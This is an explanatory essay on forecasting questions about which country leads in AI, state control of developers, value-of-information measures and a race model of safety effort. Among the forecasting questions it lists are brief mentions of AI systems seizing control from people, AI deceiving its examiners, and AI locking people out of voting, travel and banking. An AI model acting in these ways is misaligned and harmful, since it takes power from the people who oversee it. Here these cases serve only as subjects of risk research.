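# Forecasting national questions about AI: which country leads, what governments control, and why it matters for safety

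## Forecasting questions about governments and AI developers

Forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event and then checking the estimate against what happens. The modern practice grew out of tournaments in the early 2010s, funded by an American intelligence research agency, in which thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of elections, wars and treaties. A small group of them stayed accurate year after year, and people with such a record are now called superforecasters. Forecasters have since asked similar questions about artificial intelligence, many of them about states. For example, they ask whether a Chinese developer will overtake the American ones, whether Washington will take charge of a private laboratory, and what governments will ban or what agreements they will sign with each other.

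### A question and the rule that settles it

A forecasting question has a date and a rule that decides the answer. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that advises the US government, runs a public forecasting site. One question there, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by...* (2024), was whether a Chinese large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) would reach the top three of Chatbot Arena within a year. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by the votes of people who read two models' answers side by side and choose the better one.

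The written rule is called the resolution criteria. RAND's criteria specified which leaderboard column to read, which category to select and which ranks counted (1, 2 or 3). They also defined an organisation as Chinese if it had its headquarters in mainland China, if it did most of its work on language models there, or if mainland owners held or controlled at least half of it. Without this definition, forecasters would not have known whether a company with its head office in Singapore and its engineers in Beijing counted as Chinese.

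RAND opened the question on 7 October 2024 and resolved it as yes after DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, ranked third on 23 January 2025. The 88 forecasters' last collective forecast had put the chance at 30%. The base rate (how often something has happened in comparable past cases) also suggested a low probability, because American companies had dominated the top places. One yes does not refute a 30% forecast, since events with that probability should happen three times in ten, but it does worsen the forecasters' score. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. The 30% forecast scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. Distinguishing skill from luck requires averaging scores over many questions.

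*Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, from the investor's site State of AI, predicts that a Chinese lab will overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard. It leaves open whether the lab would stay first long enough to change market perception. The prediction needs only a named leaderboard and a date to become a forecasting question. The part about market perception has no rule for resolving it, so two honest judges could settle it in opposite ways.

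A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that some other event happens or does not. Suppose that in October 2024 a forecaster saw a 20% chance that the United States would relax its limits on chip sales to China within the year, and a 9% chance that it would do so and a Chinese model would also reach the top three. Her forecast that a Chinese model would reach the top three if the limits were relaxed is then 0.09 / 0.20, or 45%. If her overall forecast for the top three was 30%, the other 21 percentage points come from the 80% of cases in which the limits stay, so her forecast for those cases is 0.21 / 0.80, or about 26%. The difference between 45% and 26% measures how strongly she associates the two events, which can be related without one causing the other.

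Metaculus, a large public forecasting site, has published pairs of conditional questions. In one pair, Metaculus (2023) asked when the first "weakly general" AI system would arrive, conditional on whether a frontier lab exists in China before 2026. Forecasters give one answer for "if yes" and another for "if no", and only one of the two can ever be scored. In a second pair, *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained by a...* (2024), the condition is that a Chinese firm trains a frontier model before 2027, and forecasters estimate the probability that a Chinese frontier model will have been trained mainly on Chinese chips. An undated snapshot shows 27 forecasters at 71%.

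### Platforms, markets and panels

RAND's site is a forecasting platform that anyone can join without staking money, and it combines the individual probabilities into one. Metaculus calls its combined figure the community prediction and also keeps a group of professional forecasters, whose record is better. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, AI systems were approaching the accuracy of the community prediction by May 2026 but were still well short of the professionals. Good Judgment Open, which descends from the original tournaments, has its own leaderboard question, *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025). Forecasters divide their probability among several organisations for the ranking on a single day, 13 November 2026. If two models tie for first place, the one with the higher score wins, and if their scores are also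 equal, the one with more votes wins.

On a prediction market, people trade contracts for money. A contract that pays one dollar if the answer is yes and trades at eight cents implies a probability of about 8%. Polymarket has a contract on the leaderboard, and Polymarket Explorer's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* reproduces its rules. A Chinese company's model must score strictly higher than every other model at some point before the end of 2026, and a tie does not count. DeepSeek-R1's third place would not have qualified. An undated snapshot on Polymarket Explorer shows a price of 8%. Fortune (2026), citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 39 Arena points, or 2.7%, in March 2026. This small gap is compatible with the low price because the contract pays nothing if Chinese models only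 come close to first place.

The organisers of an expert panel choose its respondents and survey them repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Organisers can ask about questions that will not resolve for decades, and can ask respondents for their reasons. But a panel has no prices, and it has no track record on distant questions. Small teams also make forecasts. In 2026 one of them, Sentinel, gave a 73% chance that at least one Chinese model would score 160 or higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index by March 2027. The index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests into one number. Sentinel's 73% is compatible with Polymarket's 8% because Sentinel's question is about reaching a fixed score, while Polymarket's is about first place,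 which requires a higher score as the leading models improve.

### Four kinds of national question

The leaderboard questions are about where the leading developers are based, and their answers depend heavily on how "leading" or "frontier" is defined. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) drew 136 forecasters on Metaculus, which resolved it as yes in May 2024. Metaculus had already resolved *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024) as yes that February, five weeks after opening it. Yet Epoch AI, which defines the frontier in its index as the single best score at a given time, counts every frontier model since 2023 as American.

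Questions of control are about who directs AI developers, wherever they are based, such as Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025). *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, draws on forecasters and subject experts to address a similar question. Other questions are about what governments permit or forbid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes an expert panel that was asked, in one wave, when a major government would restrict the release of a model. The remaining questions are about agreements between governments, such as whether the United States and China will sign a treaty to prevent an AI arms race. A single event can bear on several of these questions. For example, a treaty that caps the size of training runs is an agreement between governments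 that also restricts developers at home and may change which country leads.

The answers to these questions could matter for the pace of AI development, because a state that pools its country's chips in one project, or forbids the largest training runs, changes how soon the most capable systems arrive. They could also matter for safety, because the country or type of owner that builds those systems first may decide how much testing and restraint go into them and what people use them for.

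*Why America Wins*, by AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios, illustrates the effect on pace. It assumes that the computing power inside a single project matters, rather than a country's total. In its scenario, China gathers 10% of the world's AI computing power into one national effort, while the leading American project has 15 to 20%. China is still somewhat behind, but much closer than it would be if its computing power stayed spread across companies. On safety, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argues for American leadership on the grounds that the Chinese Communist Party is the regime most able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule. That argument is about how a government would use a system that works, and it is little help in judging whether Chinese engineers would lose control of one more easily than American engineers. Anthropic also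 competes with the companies it is writing about.

### The list that Open Philanthropy commissioned

The most complete early collection of such questions is *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), which contains several hundred on topics from chip prices to romantic chatbots. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, funded it to get more accurate models of future AI progress. David Mathers, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research, a small consultancy, started the collection, and the forecaster Nuño Sempere finished it.

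Each question carries one to three stars for importance. Most of the three-star questions also carry a tag for the kind of work that might answer them. FT marks a question fit for a forecasting tournament. UF marks one that resembles a forecasting question but that nobody could settle with reasonable effort, so a hired group of forecasters might do better than an open contest. The other tags stand for back-of-envelope estimates, longer research and data gathering. Mathers and colleagues admitted that the line between FT and UF was fairly arbitrary, since a site with stricter rules would accept fewer questions. They worded many questions so that a "resolution council" could judge the outcome.

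They defined a leading lab as one that, within the last two years, has carried out a training run using at least a hundredth of the computing power of the largest run up to that time. If the largest run had used 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a lab with a run of 10²⁴ would qualify. The definition is generous, and it is easy to apply when developers disclose their computing power. But it doesn't take into account how good a model is, so a developer that matched the best systems with very little computing power would not count as a leading lab.

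The section headed "Who will be at the forefront of AI research?" holds most of the national questions. These are the main ones, with wording shortened:

| Question | Date | Stars | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the largest training run take place in an American, Chinese or European lab? | 2026, 2028, 2035, 2040 | 3 | UF |
| Will a private lab or a government have carried out the largest run? | 2030 | 3 | FT |
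| Will the US or Chinese government or military openly announce a project to build human-level AI? | 2026, 2030, 2045 | 3 | FT |
| Will the press report that one of them has launched such a project in secret? | 2026, 2030, 2045 | 3 | FT |
| Will the press report that either government is slowing AI on purpose, for safety? | 2026, 2030, 2045 | 3 | FT |
| Will there be an Israeli leading lab? An Indian one? | any year to 2045 | 3 | FT |
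| Will there be a Russian, Taiwanese, Japanese, South Korean, Australian or Canadian one? | any year to 2045 | 2 | none |
| Will the US government nationalize an AI lab? | 2035 | 2 | none |
| Will China, or an EU government, nationalize one? | 2027, 2035 | 1 | none |
| Will a G20 country announce a $100 billion project to build highly advanced AI? | 2040 | 2 | none |

The document gives few reasons for its star ratings. Israel got a third star because its government seemed unusually competent, as shown by its nuclear programme, and India got one because of its size and the technical skill of its people at home and abroad. A fuller reason appears elsewhere in the document, beside a one-star question on whether a pause by American labs would lead to more leading labs in China. Mathers and colleagues wrote there that people seem to think more top Chinese labs would be bad, partly because a dictatorship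 would give its AI systems worse values and handle safety problems worse, and partly because an arms race would become more likely. They reported this as a common opinion and did not argue for it.

Oddly, questions about who will be ahead often have three stars, while questions about what difference it would make have fewer. One two-star question is whether moving American research three years ahead relative to China would raise or lower the risk of AI takeover, meaning AI systems seizing control from people. A one-star question is how that risk would change if a democratic government, instead of a Western company, built the first general AI. Neither has a tag. The authors may have thought these questions too hard to make progress on, but without answers to them it is difficult to say why the three-star questions deserve their rating.

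The section on militarization goes further into control. Three questions, all with three stars and the UF tag, have the same form: if a private lab, the US government or the Chinese government is first to develop transformative AI and keeps control of it, will that actor effectively be a world government within 30 years? One suggested test is whether a lab could impose its will on Washington and Beijing together, as in the Suez crisis. A two-star question is how to rank four builders by takeover risk (the American government, an American company, the Chinese government and a Chinese company), which separates nationality from ownership more clearly than anything else in the document. Other questions cover military budgets and the size of the largest model that the United States or China will put in charge of autonomous weapons. The stated reason for the last question is that the answer would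 show whether states had handed military hardware to systems large enough to plan a takeover with it.

A separate section covers regulation, with questions about audits, chip tracking, treaties, and how much ground the United States would lose to China by capping the size of training runs.

### Developers and state bodies in late 2026

In the United States, private companies build the leading AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. Nvidia designs most of the chips these companies use, and TSMC makes those chips in Taiwan. Mathers and colleagues therefore included the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan among their questions on the speed of AI progress.

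China has a longer list of developers. Polymarket's rules name Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi, StepFun, Tencent and MiniMax, which include both large internet companies and young specialists. Many of them release open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify, while the best-known American systems stay on their owners' servers. Epoch AI lists Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, as open-weight. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, is also open-weight. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reported that it was in the top three on the independent Vals Index, behind two Claude models.

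Several American agencies matter for the questions above. The Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the export controls on chips. The Department of Energy runs the national laboratories and their supercomputers, and would be a natural civilian agency to host a government AI project. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, buys AI for the armed forces. It clashed with Anthropic in early 2026 over military use of the company's models, and The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* credits that dispute with drawing public attention to the question of state control.

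In China, the Cyberspace Administration decides which chatbots can be released to the public, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology steers industrial policy, and the People's Liberation Army is the military customer. All of them answer to the Communist Party, so the line between a private developer and the state is harder to draw than in the United States. China also has an international body to promote, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in Shanghai in July 2026, just after Kimi K3 came out. Chatham House judged that China's bid to lead on AI rules would gain little support without models that people abroad want to use.

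## How to tell which questions are worth forecasting

The list that Open Philanthropy commissioned included star ratings but few reasons for them. A more systematic way to compare questions is to estimate how much one expects the answer to each to change one's view of something more important. Forecasters call this the value of information and can calculate it from a few probabilities. A question about a shocking event often has less of it than a question about a fairly ordinary one.

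### A worked example

The calculation starts with a forecaster's prior, which is the probability she gives to the outcome that matters most, such as a catastrophe caused by AI. She then takes a question that will resolve sooner and estimates the chance of a yes, and how likely the catastrophe would be after a yes and after a no. Finally, she works out how far each of those two probabilities is from her prior and averages the distances, weighting each by the chance of the corresponding answer.

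Suppose her prior for catastrophe is 5%. Question A is whether the US government will lead a project to build advanced AI, which she thinks is 34% likely. Question B is whether a nuclear power will put an AI system in sole charge of its weapons, which she thinks is 2% likely. Her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 8% if the answer to A were yes, and to 20% if the answer to B were yes. These numbers are invented, although 34% is also a published estimate of the chance of a US government-led project. A later section examines that estimate.

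She can calculate her estimate after a no, because her estimates after a yes and after a no, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her prior of 5%. For question A, a yes contributes 0.34 × 8 = 2.72 of those 5 percentage points. The other 2.28 points come from the 66% chance of a no, so her estimate after a no is 2.28 / 0.66, or about 3.5%. For question B, a yes contributes only 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points, so her estimate after a no is 4.6 / 0.98, or about 4.7%.

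The expected absolute change for A is 0.34 × 3 + 0.66 × 1.55, or about 2.0 points. For B it is 0.02 × 15 + 0.98 × 0.31, or about 0.6 points. A yes to B would change her mind much more than a yes to A, but she will almost certainly get a no, which would barely change it. If she could learn only one of the answers, she should choose A.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's measure

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, followed the same steps but measured the size of each revision differently. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure in statistics of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a revision from q to p on a yes-or-no outcome, it is

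KL(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

and the value of information is

VOI = P(yes) × KL(estimate after yes, prior) + P(no) × KL(estimate after no, prior)

This is the expected gain in the log score, an alternative to the Brier score that gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability she assigned to what happened.

McCaslin and colleagues then divided the result by its maximum possible value, the value of learning the outcome itself. For a prior of q, this maximum is −q × ln(q) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − q). An answer that settled the outcome would score 100%, and an irrelevant one would score 0%. They did this because a person who is already nearly certain has little left to learn, so her raw scores would be tiny for every question.

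In the invented example, question A scores 2.3% of the maximum and question B scores 1.5%. A's lead is smaller than in the simple calculation because the divergence grows faster than the revision does. If a yes to B raised the estimate to 40% instead of 20%, B would outscore A with 5.9%, even though its expected absolute change would be 1.4 points, still below A's 2.0. A very unlikely event can therefore score highly on this measure if somebody thinks it would change the estimate a lot, as happened in the institute's own data.

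### The conditional-trees study

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the institute's researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers defined this as a world population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. Interviewees then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change this estimate a lot. Most interviews covered three dates, by default 2030, 2050 and 2070. The result was a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows the chance of an event and the revised chance of extinction after it. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

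The researchers found the experts through their own funders and contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the probability of extinction above 10%, so the group doesn't represent AI experts in general.

The institute's staff turned the interviews into 75 questions, although the published list marks about fifteen of them as not completed. Eight superforecasters spent roughly a minute on each question. The researchers then picked 11 questions for a longer survey, in which the same superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each, and later added two more questions. For comparison, they used ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another public forecasting site. A separate group of 11 experts had less time, so each question they saw got only four to six answers. On average, these experts gave extinction a 16.8% chance, while the superforecasters gave it 0.25%.

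Based on the superforecasters' answers, the generated questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 40). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but this result was not statistically significant (p = .10). Nine of the 13 generated questions scored higher than every popular one. Two of the popular questions, whether a language model would beat a chess grandmaster and whether an AI system could produce a full-length film, scored 0.00%.

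The comparison somewhat favored the interviewees' questions. The interviewees knew that their questions should bear on extinction, while people on public sites mostly write about whatever interests them. The researchers also chose many of the 13 because they had scored well in the one-minute round, but chose the popular questions mainly by number of users. Still, a ratio of nine is large, and it supports the modest claim that a question's popularity is a poor guide to how informative it is.

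The sample is far too small to rank individual questions. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions. One person's answers could also decide a question's rank. The top question for 2030, with an average score of 3.55%, was whether AI systems would lock large numbers of people out of voting, travel, bank accounts or similar parts of life. One superforecaster gave this a 0.5% chance but thought it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Those estimates produce a score of 25%, even though the expected absolute change in the risk is a tenth of a percentage point. The other seven superforecasters' scores averaged about 0.5%.

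That same person's score for the question had been 1.8% in the one-minute round two months earlier. Across all the 2030 questions, the superforecasters' quick scores were almost uncorrelated with their considered ones (a correlation of 0.03). The two rounds agreed much better for the later questions.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to make. Many of the superforecasters initially gave sets of numbers that could not all be true. In the worked example, a forecaster who put the total risk at 5% could not also say that question B was 34% likely and would raise the risk to 20%, because that branch alone would contribute 6.8 percentage points. The researchers' survey software caught these errors and prompted people to revise. It couldn't check whether a consistent set of numbers was accurate, and most research on forecasting accuracy covers events no more than two years away. Metaculus' *Conditional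 Trees* (2024) has since opened the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators to the public, which could at least solve the problem of having too few forecasters.

### How the questions about governments scored

The scored questions below involve governments, regulation or countries. The superforecasters' ranks are out of 23 questions and the experts' ranks are out of 13.

| Question, shortened | Superforecasters | Experts |
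|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the global response barely lowers the chance of a repeat | 6.34% (1st) | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems in some country keep many people from voting, travelling, or using their money or the internet | 3.55% (2nd) | 1.26% (5th) |
| By 2030, a nuclear power brings AI into the control of its weapons, or there are related warning signs | 0.68% (7th) | not asked |
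| By 2070, spending on AI computing is very high, experts find AI hard to make safe, and the US Congress pays little attention | 0.54% (8th) | 10.19% (2nd) |
| By 2050, corruption rises in the US or EU, autocracy spreads, or rich Americans give far less to charity | 0.26% (13th) | 0.25% (11th) |
| By 2030, there is an AI arms race between the US and China, or between private companies | 0.26% (14th) | 0.37% (10th) |
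| By 2050, a US federal, state or local government limits computing capacity | 0.13% (17th) | not asked |

The arms race question is the closest to national rivalry, and both groups found it uninformative. The superforecasters gave a race a 39% chance and the experts 38%, but neither group would have changed its estimate of extinction much after a yes. The question resolves as yes if the American and Chinese governments each spend at least 0.5% of GDP on AI research over two years, joint research papers become half as common, and the smaller economy is at least 70% of the size of the larger. It also resolves as yes if private AI investment reaches 0.5% of world output and no technology company is far ahead of the next. A private boom without any race between states would therefore be enough, so the question's low score for informativeness is weak evidence about rivalry between governments.

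The two groups differed most on the question about Congress. The experts thought the scenario was 19% likely and, on average, that it would multiply the risk by about four, while the superforecasters thought it was 38% likely and would hardly change the risk. The experts' high average may again come from one or two people. When McCaslin and colleagues adjusted for each person's tendency to give high or low scores, the question fell from second to eighth. The expert who suggested it had also wanted the scenario to require that more than a fifth of the world's computing power be outside the United States and Europe, but the question writers left this out.

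The question about limits on computing capacity may have scored low because its wording is too broad. A single town's cap on hardware would settle it, and forecasters would learn little about the risk of extinction from that.

Several questions closer to government policy didn't get past the one-minute round, and McCaslin and colleagues report no scores for them. One was whether the United States and China would both belong to an international body that checks compliance with AI standards, with a budget of at least $20 million and leaders who understand extinction risk. Another was whether a single American AI programme would receive 0.5% of federal spending over four years before 2040, in what historians later agreed was a race with another country. This was the closest question in the study to one about a government-led project. A third was about low US-China cooperation, measured by joint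 papers together with treaties, chip export controls or trade. A fourth was whether at least 80% of spending on AI computing would be in the United States or Europe when the annual total first passed $1 trillion.

Some interviewees' ideas about governments never made it into a finished question. One interviewee suggested "no progress" on AI regulation by 2030 as a warning sign, but the finished question was about private investment and public opinion instead. Another worried about a world "at the whim of authoritarian states or a few powerful corporations", but the staff never completed the question about it. Other questions were further from AI policy, such as whether a state would use a biological weapon developed with AI, or whether an American president would believe in popular conspiracy theories.

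None of the study's 75 questions was about which country's developers would lead or whether a state would nationalize a developer, so the study hardly measures the value of such questions. It also used extinction as its only outcome. A question about whether Chinese or American companies will lead could score near zero by that measure and still be very informative about who will hold power afterwards.

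### Foretell's three worlds

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, took a different approach in a pilot project called Foretell. *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (Axios, 2020) described the problem: crowds are good at forecasting specific events in the near future but struggle with the broad questions that matter to policymakers. Foretell combined forecasts with scenario planning, in which analysts describe several possible futures and plan for each. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, credits the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others with the idea of combining the two.

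In *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today*, Aiken and Page (2020) built their scenarios around two uncertainties, the level of tension between the United States and China and the strength of the AI industry. In "Domestic & Securitized", tension is high and the industry is weak, the two economies separate almost completely, and defence money replaces private investment. In "Virtually Integrated", tension fades, the industry thrives, and technology companies hire remote workers all over the world. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tension is high but the industry still thrives, and American politics centres on the conflict between economic and security interests. They left out a world with low tension and a weak industry because its most likely cause was a long slump in AI, which would make AI less central to security.

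They then worked backwards to signs that should appear within 3 to 18 months, and matched most of them to statistics that forecasters could predict:

| Indicator | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China tension (trade, bans on companies, visas, territorial conflicts) | up | down | up |
| US defence spending on AI research | up | down | up |
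| Commercial AI investment (job postings, revenue, fundraising) | down | up | up |
| Migration of skilled workers | down | up | more contentious |
| Openness of research | down | up | more contentious |

The table shows why the choice of indicators matters. New American bans on Chinese companies would count against "Virtually Integrated", but they wouldn't help to distinguish the other two worlds, because tension rises in both. Commercial investment is much more useful for telling those two apart. This is the reasoning behind the value of information, but without numbers. Aiken and Page chose their indicators by judgement and did not ask forecasters how much each one would change the probability of a scenario.

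*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) used the crowd's forecasts to link these trends to the scenarios. It focused on departures from trend, meaning the difference between a result and what past data would lead one to expect. Suppose visas for Chinese researchers had been falling by 5% a year and the crowd now expected a 20% fall. The extra 15 points would be a sign of rising tension. CSET checked the method after 16 such questions had resolved and found early signs that the crowd could spot departures from trend. This tested only the short-range forecasts, so it couldn't show whether the indicators pointed to the right scenario.

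Aiken and Page gave no rule for deciding which of the three worlds had come about, so any verdict on 2025 would be a matter of opinion, and CSET doesn't seem to have published one. In a later trial on the relationship between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley, CSET brought crowd forecasts into a debate among experts and policymakers because it thought numbers alone lacked the context to show why they mattered. In January 2022, CSET made Foretell part of a larger forecasting programme to support US government decisions. RAND's forecasting site now hosts the project's posts.

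### Causes and decisions

A question can be informative about an outcome without being about one of its causes. McCaslin and colleagues did not limit their interviewees to causes, so some of the results are easy to misread. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, Will Aldred noted that the experts seemed to think extinction was more than twice as likely with a "warning shot" (an early, serious incident that reveals a danger) than without one. Aldred pointed out that a warning shot would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but could also make extinction less likely by pushing governments and companies to act.

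The institute replied that very few experts had answered the question, and that the event it described, AI systems locking people out of parts of public life, might not provoke a useful response. In a separate project with many of the same people, the institute had asked about warning shots that killed many people or did great damage. The worried participants in that project lowered their estimates of catastrophe, mostly for the reason Aldred gave.

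Questions about state control have the same difficulty. A forecaster might become more worried on hearing that the US government had taken over an AI developer, because governments are more likely to do this once the technology has become alarming. She could still believe that the takeover itself made everyone safer. The rise from 5% to 8% in the worked example is therefore not enough for her to decide whether to oppose a government-led project. She would have to compare two cases in which the technology was equally dangerous and only the government's decision differed.

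An answer helps somebody make a decision only if it could change what they do. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a foundation can spend $3 million on training independent AI auditors. It values the auditors at $10 million if the United States passes a law requiring outside testing, and at nothing otherwise. With a 20% chance of the law, the expected benefit is $2 million, so the foundation keeps its money. If it could learn in advance whether the law would pass, it would pay for the training only when the auditors would be needed, for a net gain of $7 million. Knowing the answer is therefore worth 0.20 × $7 million, or $1.4 million, even if the law would not change the foundation's estimate of extinction risk. An answer that raised that estimate from 5% to 8% would be worth nothing to the foundation if it would fund the same work either way.

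*Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for practical questions like these. According to the post, forecasters already have good questions about what AI systems will be able to do, but people who campaign for AI regulation rarely forecast whether they have enough political power to get it. Explicit forecasts would force them to think about the politics and would expose their blind spots.

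The post proposes four questions. The most relevant to governments is whether, by the end of 2028, US law will require outside tests before companies release some AI systems to the public. Systems above a set capability threshold would need further tests before release, covering whether users could bring out the dangerous ability and how easily someone could access the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). Another question is whether such a law, if it exists, will also require tests for whether the system deliberately deceives its examiners. The other two are about companies. One is whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, would fill its seats with enough safety expertise by the end of 2025. The other is whether a developer whose model could help people make weapons of mass destruction would break a published safety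 commitment.

The post expresses doubt that superforecasters' skill carries over to the AI questions that matter most for deciding what to do. It gives more weight to written reasoning, which people can later compare with events. For example, before ChatGPT, one forecaster used a historical base rate to reach a median date of 2072 for general AI, while another extrapolated from computing power and reached 2034. A record like this can show which approach worked better, even when too few questions have resolved to score anyone reliably.

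An informative question can also resolve too late to help with a decision. The experts in the conditional-trees study found questions for 2050 to 2070 much more informative than those for 2030, with average scores of 5.9% and 0.63% (p = .043). But a legislator voting on a testing law in 2027 would get more use from a less informative question that resolves before the vote.

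## How rivalry and central control may change safety effort

A forecaster needs a causal explanation to judge whether a disaster becomes more likely when Chinese developers catch up with American ones, or when the US government merges the country's AI companies into one project. The usual explanation is that developers who fear losing a race put less effort into safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this idea into a small mathematical model, and several later models build on it.

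### The race model

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, which represents how quickly it could finish without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

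A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. An enmity of 0 means the team doesn't mind who wins, and an enmity of 1 means it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. It would then win, and would avoid disaster with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e) × s. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as

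s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, because a lower level would add risk to a race it is already winning and a higher one would tempt the laggard to overtake. The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives it as a special case of a broader model.

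If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.2, and it would prefer that small chance of success to a rival's victory, which it values at zero. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a level of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The laggard could still overtake with a level just under 0.3, but it already expects 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from staying behind. With an enmity of 0.3 or less, the same lead would allow complete safety.

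The lead is measured as a fraction of the delay that complete precautions would cause. A three-month lead would be 0.3 if those precautions would delay a project by ten months, but less than 0.1 if they would delay it by three years. Nobody knows how long the delay would be for advanced AI, so forecasters can infer little about safety from a lead in months without guessing at it.

The formula also depends on the laggard's enmity but not the leader's, because how much the leader would hate to lose doesn't affect the level at which the laggard gives up. In a race that an American developer leads, the enmity that matters is how bad Chinese decision-makers think an American victory would be.

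### The number of teams and what they know

To study more than one race at a time, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill and resources mostly decide who wins. When it is low, a team can gain a lot by skipping precautions. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
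|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When all capabilities are public, this is because adding teams tends to narrow the gap between the top two. When µ is 2, that gap averages 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. A team far behind second place has no effect on the leader's safety, so the number of developers matters less than the gap between the top two.

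As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. With µ at 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

Teams are always safest when they know nothing, even about themselves, because they cannot tell whether the race is close and so have less reason to cut corners. Of the other two cases, secrecy is usually safer, but openness is safer in the last row of the table, where enmity and µ are both low. There, public information lets a weak team see that the leader is too far ahead to be worth chasing.

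Racing also lowers the teams' own expected payoffs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a paper on getting developers to promise to share very large profits, calculates these payoffs with the same model. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ at 1, the winner's safety averages one third, so each team has an expected payoff of about 0.17. If both teams could trust an agreement to be completely safe, each would expect 0.5.

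### Which forecasts correspond to the model

Several quantities in the model have rough equivalents among the questions that forecasters ask:

| Term in the model | Closest forecasting question | Why the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | How many months will the best Chinese model trail the best American one? | The nearest rival may be in the same country |
| Number of teams | How many leading developers will there be? | Only those close to first place affect the leader |
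| Enmity | Will the two governments impose new sanctions, or clash over Taiwan? | Enmity compares a rival's victory with a disaster |
| Information | Will developers have to disclose their results? Will spies obtain them? | Leaders act on what they believe, which may be wrong |

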